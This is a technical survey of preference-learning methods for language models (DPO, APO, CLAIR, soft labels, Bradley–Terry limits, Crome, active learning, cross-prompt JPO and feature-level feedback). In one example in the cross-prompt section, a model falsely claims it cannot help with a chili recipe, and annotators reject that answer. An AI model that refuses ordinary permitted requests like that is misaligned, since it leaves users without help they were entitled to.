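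The proposed explanation is that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, the "delta", as well as from the quality of the chosen one. If the chosen answers skip steps in a calculation less often than the rejected ones, training makes skipped steps less likely. A stronger model that still sometimes skips a step can therefore benefit, even if copying the chosen answers would not help it.

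This is compatible with much of what D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found. Their warning applies when training raises the probability of weak answers, which DPO may or may not do. APO-down prevents that increase and still learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning learns only from the chosen answers, and on the UltraFeedback pairs it lowered the model's score by 1.95 points even at the best checkpoint, whereas DPO and both APO variants raised it. The developers of Olmo 3 also found that imitating the chosen answers hurt their model, while DPO on the pairs helped it.

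The two papers are harder to reconcile on whether a gap in quality is enough. In another dataset, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used Llama 3's own answers as rejected and new answers from GPT-4 Turbo as chosen. Although the chosen answers came from a much stronger model, DPO lowered the best score by 5.00 points and APO-zero by 1.70. Plain imitation of the chosen answers raised it by 2.45. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that many differences between the two models' answers were irrelevant to quality, and that DPO and similar objectives exploit any difference that lowers the loss.

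If so, learning from the difference between two answers works only when they differ mainly in quality. The pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* may have met this condition better than the pairs of Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo answers. Testing this would require pairs in which the quality gap and the irrelevant differences vary independently.

### Near-ties and clear wins

A preference pair also looks the same whether the annotator hesitated or decided at once. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that both answers had equal scores in about 17 percent of UltraFeedback's pairs. GPT-4 supplied those scores, so human annotators might rate a different share of pairs as equal.

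Repeated judgments would reveal preference strength. If 100 annotators compared answers A and B, a near-tie might split them 55 to 45 and a clear win for A 95 to 5. The Bradley–Terry model turns these splits into score differences of 0.20 and 2.94. With only one judgment per pair, both cases can be recorded as a win for A. The loss for that pair, −log σ(d), where d is the difference in score, keeps falling as d grows, so training on that pair alone would keep widening the gap without limit. If the dataset contains enough similar pairs, a reward model can recover some of the missing information, because near-ties will go one way about as often as the other.

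A soft label replaces the choice with a probability q that A is the better answer. The loss becomes

soft-label loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) equals q. Training now has a reason to stop at a difference of 0.20 for the near-tie and 2.94 for the clear win. In DPO with β at 0.1, A must become about 7 times as probable relative to B in the first case and about 6 trillion times in the second. The remaining problem is where to get q. Several annotators can vote, an annotator can state how strong the preference is, or a model can estimate it. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate preference strength.

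Gu and colleagues used a form of soft labeling called preference-aligned distillation (PAD), which trains a small student model to match a teacher's probabilities for every ranking of a set of answers. PAD first scores each answer by the average log-probability that the teacher assigns to its tokens. This score favors common wording, so "pros and cons" scores higher than "cons and pros" although they mean the same. To correct for this, PAD also gives the teacher a multiple-choice question about which answer is best, and mixes the probability the teacher assigns to each option into that answer's score. It then calculates the probability of every ranking. Three answers have 6 rankings and five have 120, so Gu and colleagues split larger sets into small groups.

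The soft labels helped the Gemma student much less on other benchmarks than on AlpacaEval 2. They raised its score by 0.9 points on Arena-Hard and 0.2 points on grade-school mathematics, compared with training on the teacher's single best ranking.

Another approach is to train the language model to reproduce the size of each difference in score. Direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), the method of Nath, Jung and colleagues, starts by training a reward model, which they call the oracle, on the preference pairs. The language model gets an extra output that predicts scores of its own, and its loss has two parts. The main part is

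(oracle's score difference − language model's score difference)²

One part of DRDO's loss trains the language model to reproduce the difference between the oracle's scores for two answers. If the oracle scores A only 0.1 above B, the language model learns to reproduce a difference of 0.1. The other part raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the language model doesn't yet clearly favor the chosen answer. DRDO does not use a reference model.

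To test DRDO on weak preferences, the researchers selected two sets of about 10,000 pairs from human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. In one set, the annotators were confident and the two summaries differed a lot. In the other, the annotators were uncertain and the summaries were similar. The researchers trained models on each set with DRDO and DPO, then had GPT-4o compare the models' summaries of news articles. DRDO beat DPO in 79.8 percent of cases after training on the uncertain pairs and in 79.1 percent after training on the confident pairs. DRDO was clearly better, but if that were mainly because of how it handles near-ties, its lead should have been noticeably larger on the uncertain pairs.

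Other comparisons showed a smaller advantage. DRDO won 61.6 percent of comparisons with DPO on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4o judged each method's summaries against human-written ones, DRDO's win rate was only about six percentage points higher than DPO's. On UltraFeedback prompts, DRDO averaged win rates above 70 percent for several models, but the judge was the same oracle that had supplied the training scores.

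Developers can also leave the DPO loss as it is and change β for each pair. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, had three commercial language models rate each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs for the size of the gap between the answers and for confidence that the recorded preference was justified. Both ratings run from 0 to 1. The value of β for a pair is then

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × gap × confidence

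A pair with a harmful answer and a safe one might be rated 0.9 for both gap and confidence, which gives a β of 0.25. A pair with a debatable difference in style, rated 0.2 for gap and 0.5 for confidence, would get a β of 0.06.

Changing β for a pair has a different effect from giving the pair more weight in the loss. DPO widens the gap between two answers with a force of β × σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the logarithm of how much more probable the chosen answer has become relative to the rejected one. The table shows this force at the two ends of the range.

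| Δ | Force at β = 0.3 | Force at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

At the start, a clear win influences training ten times as strongly as a near-tie, but once Δ passes about 10, the near-tie has more influence. In a 200-token answer, raising each token's probability by about 5 percent is enough to reach that point. A high β therefore makes the model learn a preference early but stop sooner, and long training could undo some of the intended emphasis on clear wins.

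He and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO at the best of three values of β. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Random β for each pair | DPO, best single β | SP2DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 42.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 7.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 |
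| Mistral 7B | 13.68 | not reported | 32.57 | 31.23 |

The rated values of β worked better than random ones, so the ratings contained useful information. But they beat a single well-chosen β on only two of the four models, and on one of those by just 0.1 points. That comparison also uses the best of several combinations of judge and instructions, selected on the benchmark itself. The recommended default, which combines all the judges, scored slightly below ordinary DPO on each of the three models for which He and colleagues report it. However, developers who use it don't have to search for a good β for every new model.

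### When annotators disagree

A 60 to 40 split between answers A and B can mean that every annotator found them nearly equal, or that 60 percent strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a score difference of 0.41 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a weak preference from a divided population.

With more than two answers, disagreement can change which answer ranks first. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that the dataset compares each pair equally often, with a different annotator making each choice.

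| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, and 60 percent prefer A to C. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most actually prefer A.

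This result follows from maximum likelihood, because at the best fit the model predicts the same total number of wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same competition, so when every pair is compared equally often, the scores must rank the answers by average win rate.

Choosing B may be reasonable, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent of people rank A last. A majority vote between the two would select A, but the Borda count, which compares average ranks, selects B. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data are using the Borda count, whether or not they intend to. The outcome also depends on how many comparisons of each pair they collect. If the dataset contained ten comparisons of A with B for each comparison of A with C and each comparison of B with C, the fitted model would put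 A first and predict that 58 percent of people prefer it to B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats such disagreement as a case of hidden context, information that affects an annotator's choice but is not available to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is the annotator's group. Mixed datasets can have the same problem. A reward model trained on both HH-RLHF and LMArena without being given the source of each pair has to fit one score to their opposing standards on refusals.

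*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. If each annotator's favorite answer gets 2 points, the next one 1 and the last one 0, then A scores 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. B scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The averages are 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, but A's scores are spread twice as widely. A wide spread can alert developers to hidden context. Developers can also use the spread to train the language model more cautiously, for example by rewarding answers that score well even with the people who like them least, which would favor B.

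A distribution shows that people disagree about an answer, but not which people like it. A model would still need information about each user to give them the answer that suits them. *Distributional Preference Learning* also does not establish under what conditions its method estimates the distributions accurately. This uncertainty is serious when each annotator judges only a few pairs, because divided opinions and careless judgments could produce the same choices.

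### What does the Bradley–Terry model recover?

The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the three-answer example exactly. The model requires the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C to equal the odds of preferring A to C. In the example, the odds of preferring A to B and of preferring A to C are both 1.5, while the odds of preferring B to C are infinite.

Pukdee and colleagues worked out which datasets do fit. One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then

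r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

where p₊(y) is the probability of drawing y as the chosen answer and p₋(y) the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. An answer that is three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has a score of log 3, or 1.1. The converse also holds in a weaker form. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent distributions would produce exactly the same preferences.

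Developers can meet this condition by design, for instance by always taking the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, as in part of the data for Olmo 3. According to the formula, a reward model trained on such pairs would score an answer by how much more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak model is. The score would reflect differences in quality, but also any stylistic habits that distinguish the two models. A perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't mean that the scores reflect what people value.

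When someone edits the rejected answer to produce the chosen one, the two are nearly the same text, so the pair strongly violates the independence condition. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may describe such data poorly, although it can still fit dependent pairs in some cases. Testing for independence directly is difficult with long texts.

When preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, the closest such model depends most on the pairs that are compared most often, which is why extra comparisons of A with B changed the winner in the example. Pukdee and colleagues measured the error on artificial preferences. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the model and 6.6 points when they didn't. More data reduces the second error but cannot eliminate it.

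DPO has an additional limitation because its scores come from the language model's own probabilities. A real language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't change every probability independently. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO therefore finds the closest set of scores the language model can produce, again giving the most weight to the most frequent comparisons.

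In one constructed example, three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the model starts by giving each a probability of one third. The model has a single adjustable weight, which makes the second-best answer more probable and the best one less probable, or the reverse. If nearly all comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO adjusts the weight in favor of the second-best answer. With β at 10, the best answer's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.30, the second-best answer's rises to 0.37, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.97. This happens even with unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If all pairs were compared equally often, DPO would make the best answer more probable.

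Language models have billions of weights, so the example proves only that such a reversal is possible. Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the scores can move in directions the language model can't represent. They report that it consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify two properties of a dataset that determine how quickly a reward model learns from it. The margin is the difference between two answers' true scores. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the difference, so near-ties require the most precise estimates. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in use. In the earlier example, the correct answer was always the longer one in training, so connectivity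 is zero if that pattern doesn't hold in use.

Spacing the true scores more evenly in artificial data, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. Rejected answers that were far too easy or far too hard to beat led to low connectivity and poor accuracy. Improving connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, treating another reward model's preferences as correct. The margins here are differences in the learned scores, since nobody knows the true scores.

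| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (answers to Reddit posts) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have larger margins than SHP, but they concentrate on safety and cover fewer of the differences that matter on general prompts. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test prompts. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but developers can calculate connectivity before training a reward model and use it to compare ways of collecting pairs.

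## Can better-chosen pairs remove the ambiguity?

An annotator's choice between two answers can reveal more about their reasons if the answers differ in the right ways. In the correctness-and-length example, three weightings fitted the recorded choices equally well: correctness only, length only, and both. Suppose a developer considers each equally likely and then collects ten more choices, all in favor of the correct answer. The new probability of each weighting is proportional to the probability it gives those ten choices. If the two answers in each pair are equally long, only the weight on correctness matters, so the ten choices have probabilities of 0.88¹⁰, 0.50¹⁰ and 0.73¹⁰ under the three weightings, or about 0.28, 0.001 and 0.04. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the middle row of the table.

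| Ten further pairs | Correctness only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is 100 words longer, as before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Answers are equally long | 0.86 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| Correct answer is 100 words shorter | 0.997 | less than 0.001 | 0.003 |

Ten more pairs like the original ones would not reduce the ambiguity. Real answers differ in far more than two features, so someone has to write or find pairs that differ in only a few.

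### Revising an answer

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) produces closely matched pairs by editing one answer to make the other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected one. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, then makes small changes to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement. This revision becomes the chosen answer without a judge comparing the two. In one example, Llama 3 said that two of the restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected the number to three while keeping the outline of the answer.

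To test the method, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. For each dataset, the table shows the percentage of distinct tokens in a pair of answers that appear in both. It also shows the percentage-point gain on two versions of MixEval-Hard, at the best checkpoint and with whichever pair-based objective worked best.

| Dataset | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | Shared tokens | Gain, June 2024 questions | Gain, August 2024 questions |
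|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama 3's own | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43.11% | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| On-policy judging | Llama 3's own | Llama 3's own, preferred by GPT-4 Turbo | 39.06% | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Off-policy judging | From UltraFeedback | From UltraFeedback | 18.05% | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| Stronger Preferred | Llama 3's own | GPT-4 Turbo's, written from scratch | 24.35% | −1.20 | +2.25 |

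The gain of 7.65 points, which required APO-zero, closed 45 percent of the gap between Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. On the August questions, CLAIR's lead over judging the model's own answers shrank to 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2, judging the model's own answers did better, gaining 7.63 points to CLAIR's 5.08. The evidence for revising answers rather than judging them is therefore mixed.

The comparison with Stronger Preferred is clearer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both datasets, so this control separates the benefit of a strong writer from the benefit of closely matched pairs. Imitating the revisions added only 0.65 points, and imitating the answers written from scratch helped Llama 3 more, so those answers were apparently good examples. But training Llama 3 to prefer them to its own answers hurt its performance on the June questions.

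Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a result that may explain the harm. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions p₊ and p₋, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (p₊(y) / p₋(y))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". In Stronger Preferred, the rejected answers come from the reference model itself, so p₋ equals π₀. With β at 1, the formula then reduces to p₊, and DPO amounts to imitating the chosen answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. An answer that GPT-4 Turbo is twice as likely to write as Llama 3 would have its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model to exaggerate GPT-4 Turbo's habits along with its strengths.

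Pan and colleagues instead argue that contrast helps mainly because it tends to raise the quality of the chosen answers. They found that improving the chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the imitation results, and their formula assumes that the answers in a pair are independent, which is not true of CLAIR's pairs.

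### Later tests of closely matched pairs

Developers can also look for close pairs among answers that models have already written. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each pair by how much of the difference between its answers is useful:

DCRM = (σ(reward difference) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn one answer into the other. The log-probability difference measures how much the two answers differ in likelihood under the reference model. A high DCRM means that a reward model gives clearly different quality scores to two otherwise similar answers.

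Across datasets, the average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval after DPO. Edit distance alone correlated at −0.51 and the reward difference alone at 0.43, so closer pairs and clearer differences in quality were both associated with larger gains. When Huang and Goyal picked the pair with the highest DCRM from the available answers to each prompt, the trained models improved further. This supports the idea behind CLAIR only indirectly, because nobody revised an answer. DCRM also inherits the reward model's biases. If the reward model overvalues lists, a pair that differs only in the use of lists gets a high DCRM.

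One of their comparisons suggests that some of the damage from Stronger Preferred may have come from wrong labels and not from distant pairs. They labeled the same pairs of answers, from Gemma 2 9B and the weaker Mistral 7B, in two ways. Training a small Llama 3.2 model on a reward model's choices raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.15 to 20.01 percent. Always marking Gemma's answer as chosen, the same kind of rule that Stronger Preferred used, lowered it to 10.31 percent. The reward model had preferred Mistral's answer in roughly 30 percent of pairs, so the fixed rule probably mislabeled many of them. The rule also made Gemma's style a perfect predictor of being chosen. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained model learned to use more too.

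It is less clear how much the two answers in a pair should differ in quality. *AIR* (2025) recommends moderate differences between answers that both score highly. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) adds that picking the best of many candidates widens the differences but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers.

Close pairs are easier to find when a model acts in steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training data for agents that fill in web pages, with an automatic checker that passes or fails each action. It recommends finding two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged, for instance because one set a task's priority to "High", as instructed, and the other set it to "Low". The pair then isolates that decision, whereas comparing the two whole attempts would penalize every step of the failed one. The paper offers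 this as practical advice and does not report a controlled test of the two kinds of pair.

### Changing one feature at a time

A CLAIR revision can improve clarity, correctness and engagement at once. Counterfactual augmentation is more selective, because it also trains a reward model on artificial pairs that show whether and how the preference should change when one feature changes.

If developers know which spurious feature worries them, they can vary it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues take pairs in which neither answer has the feature, such as jargon, and have a language model add it to the rejected answer, so the reward model trains on pairs in which the answer with jargon is rejected. In the worked example, this would mean padding the wrong answer until it is longer than the correct one. Too many such pairs could teach a reward model to penalize a harmless feature, so the procedure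 lets developers add ordinary examples, chosen to reflect how often the feature occurs.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid naming any spurious features. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs.

1. **Pairs that differ in one aspect of quality.** A language model lists the features that should determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, while trying to leave the rest alone. The better version is the chosen answer.
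2. **Ties.** Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them as equally good. Neither answers the new question, so whatever still separates them, such as length or formatting, should not affect the score.

The loss for a tie is the soft-label loss with q at 0.5, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. In the worked example, both answers address an unrelated question and have a correctness of 0, so a 100-word difference in length makes their scores differ by w₂. The loss is 0.69 for the correctness-only weighting, 0.81 for the mixed one and 1.13 for length only. A tie therefore pushes the weight on length towards zero, even though nobody has identified length as a problem. This may not hold for a neural network, which could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic.

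Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the artificial answers. Of the artificial pairs, they kept only those that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for their Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and RRM is an earlier augmentation method.

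| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
| Difficult chat | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

Crome helped most with safety and did slightly worse than RRM on both chat parts. Another test, reWordBench, rewrites prompts and answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that directly compares two answers beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewriting. Its accuracy was still 19.78 percent lower than on RewardBench, versus 21.54 percent lower for RRM, so it kept much of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes. Removing the ties made Crome worse on both benchmarks.

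The study also used the reward models to choose among answers from Gemma 2 9B. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.79 percent of cases and the ordinary reward model's pick in 21.88 percent, with ties in the rest. Crome's lead grew with the number of candidates, which is encouraging because more candidates give a reward model's biases more chances to affect the choice. But picking the best of 32 answers is much milder optimization than RLHF, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one bias can strengthen another.

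### Features that nobody varied

A matched pair resolves the ambiguity only for features that someone thought to match or vary. If the correct answer in each equal-length pair also sounds more confident, the pairs still don't show whether people prefer it for being correct or for sounding confident. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may change other features when it rewrites an answer, so their rewrites only approximate a change in one feature.

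CLAIR's pairs are also less minimal than the name suggests. Fewer than half of the distinct tokens in a pair appear in both answers, and turning one answer into the other takes 1,108 single-character edits on average. After training with CLAIR and APO-zero, the model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts were about 520 characters longer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to add length, but that requires knowing in advance that length is a problem.

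The reviser's habits also enter the data. In the restaurant example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count but also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The pair doesn't show whether the correction or the remark made the revision better. Since GPT-4 Turbo writes every chosen answer in CLAIR and none of the rejected ones, any habit in its revisions becomes a spurious feature. Users' edits introduce the users' habits in the same way, though a developer may want the model to learn some of those.

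Crome partly avoids this because it both improves and worsens answers, so the rewritten version is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. If the two cases are about equally common, the rewriter's style no longer predicts the choice. But the language model still decides which features count as quality, and if its list leaves out something users care about, the artificial pairs will not teach it.

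### Choosing the next comparison

Another approach is active learning, in which an algorithm uses what it has learned so far to select the next comparison. It often chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the annotator's choice minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For the three equally likely weightings, the expected gains in bits are as follows.

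| Pair | Uncertainty about the choice | Uncertainty if the weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is 100 words longer | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Answers are equally long | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Correct answer is 100 words shorter | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Answers are equally correct and equally long | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The algorithm would ask about a short correct answer and a longer wrong one, but not about two equally good answers. Nobody could predict the choice between two equally good answers, but every weighting predicts the same even split, so the choice would not help tell the weightings apart.

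Merker, Walker and Bobu apply this rule to robots in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). A person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person. People can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations may show clearly that the mug should avoid the laptop but not how far it should stay from the other person. An existing method detects which features the demonstrations conveyed poorly, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

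The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It is then uncertain mostly about the poorly taught features, so the information-gain rule selects pairs of movements that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when choosing.

In simulations of a robot arm, this approach earned 13.0 percent more reward than standard active learning after five comparisons and 11.3 percent more after ten. Its largest advantage in any setting was 30.8 percent, after four comparisons. In a study with 12 people, who watched simulated movements, the adjusted starting estimates and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they helped more together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so this study did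 not test how well the approach identifies them. In the simulations, mistaking a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one made the starting estimates worse.

Explanations also had drawbacks. If people judge only the distance to the person, their choices contain no information about how to weigh that distance against the other goals. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. Some participants also disliked having to ignore the rest of the task.

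The robot chose among movements described by a short list of known features. Language model answers have no such list, and active learning for language models usually relies on cruder signals. *CoAct* (2026) describes methods that select prompts where the model's output is most uncertain, or pairs where the predicted preference is closest to even. These methods can waste comparisons on true near-ties, like the one in the last row of the table.

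*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection gave little or no benefit over random selection when DPO used fresh answers from the model being trained. It tested small models and one strategy, which selected uncertain prompts and then filtered the pairs by reward difference. The paper attributes the result to the variety of the model's own answers and to how much the model already knew. The strategy wasn't designed to choose pairs that separate rival explanations, so the result doesn't show that doing so would fail. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves that its selection method needs close to the fewest possible labels to learn the reward, but leaves open how much a better reward model would improve the language model.

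### Comparing answers to different prompts

Each pair so far contains two answers to the same prompt, so these pairs can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks annotators to compare answers to different prompts and decide which one better serves its own prompt.

In one example, a user asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the answer suggested dry skin and a bath. Another user asked for chili recipes, and the model claimed it could not help. Annotators had rejected both answers when comparing each with another answer to the same prompt, but when comparing the two with each other, they preferred the one about the dog because it at least answered the question. When both answers had won or both had lost their same-prompt comparisons, annotators still had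 a clear preference in 71 percent of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the earlier loser 19 percent of the time, since a rejected answer to one prompt may be better than a chosen answer to another.

Joint preference optimization (JPO) trains on these choices. It replaces the probability of the answer in the DPO loss with the joint probability of prompt and answer. If both prompts are the same, the prompt's probability cancels and JPO is identical to DPO.

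Bansal and colleagues used JPO to train Mistral 7B on ordinary and cross-prompt comparisons together. JPO beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries of Reddit posts and 3.3 points on helpful dialogue, measured by win rate against reference answers. JPO used twice as many comparisons as DPO in those tests, but with an equal number it still led by 4.2 points on summaries. On AlpacaEval 2, it led by 1.8 points. For the summaries and dialogue, ChatGPT supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to ChatGPT's judgments.

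Comparing answers to different prompts could also help separate features. Even if the correct answer to each prompt is always the longer one, a short correct answer to one prompt may be compared with a long wrong answer to another. Bansal and colleagues paired prompts at random and did not test whether this helps. Such comparisons are also harder to interpret, because a good length for one prompt may be a bad one for another. People agreed with each other somewhat less often on them. For summaries, agreement was 62 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary pairs. Some comparisons make little sense, such as one between an answer about cooking fried rice and an answer about stealing a neighbor's wifi, where helpfulness is good in the first case and harmful in the second. Bansal and colleagues suggest checking how similar two prompts are before pairing their answers.

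## What is gained when people judge single features?

An annotator can also compare two answers one feature at a time, for instance by saying which has the better length. This feature-level feedback can resolve an ambiguity that overall choices on the same pairs cannot. Suppose the correct answer is 100 words longer in each of ten pairs, and the annotator cares only about correctness. Ten overall choices leave the three weightings from the earlier example (correctness only, length only and both) equally likely. When judging each feature separately, the annotator picks the correct answer for correctness all ten times but, being indifferent to length, picks the longer answer for length five times and the shorter one five times. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for each feature's contribution to the score, these judgments raise the probability of the correctness-only weighting from 0.33 to 0.96.

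### Mushrooms and what people leave unsaid

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combined both kinds of judgment in a mushroom-picking task. Each mushroom has six features (texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. Its score is a weighted sum:

R = θ₁R₁(texture) + θ₂R₂(color) + … + θ₆R₆(smell)

R₆ scores the possible smells, and θ₆ sets how much smell counts. A person compares two mushrooms as wholes and then feature by feature, and the reward model minimizes

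joint loss = (1 − β) × whole-example loss + β × feature loss

Both parts are Bradley–Terry losses. The whole-example loss uses the difference in R, and the feature loss sums one term per feature, using the differences in R₁, R₂ and so on. The β here, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, worked best at 0.5.

The feature loss does not contain the weights θ, so if someone prefers a pleasant smell to a stinky one, the model learns how to rank smells but not how much smell matters relative to color. To teach the model these weights, Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe which features mattered. They then infer that a feature someone leaves out probably did not matter. This idea comes from pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond their literal words. The procedure has three steps.

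1. The person picks a mushroom and names the features that decided the choice.
2. The algorithm treats all other features as irrelevant to that choice.
3. It exchanges the two mushrooms' values on the irrelevant features, in every possible combination, and keeps the person's choice as the label for each new pair.

If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the person names only color, this produces 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra pairs. In the correctness-and-length example, an annotator who picks the long correct answer and mentions only correctness would supply one extra pair without anyone having to write it. In that pair, a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, which is the comparison that distinguishes the three weightings.

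When someone doesn't mention a feature, Peng and colleagues assume only that it was irrelevant for the values in that pair, not that it never matters. This caution is sensible because people have little reason to mention a feature on which the options are equal. If both mushrooms smell pleasant, for example, swapping their smells changes nothing, but smell could still matter in other pairs.

### Results with simulated and real people

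Peng and colleagues simulated a person who answered every question perfectly, using reward functions in which one, three or all six features mattered. They measured how much probability the learned reward assigned to the truly best mushroom. Feature comparisons and exchanged pairs each made learning faster than overall choices alone, and using both was fastest. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. This fits the method, since one relevant feature allows up to 31 exchanged pairs, three allow up to 7 and six allow none.

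A second test used descriptions that real people wrote about flights with eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than a method using overall choices alone, even though some descriptions were messy.

Finally, 36 people judged mushrooms, 12 for each type of question, and each person answered 30 questions. The reward models trained on all three kinds of feedback were again the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. However, the participants calculated how tasty each mushroom was using scoring rules the researchers had taught them, rather than expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report the relevant features when they know them, but someone who compares two essays may not know which features determined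 their preference.

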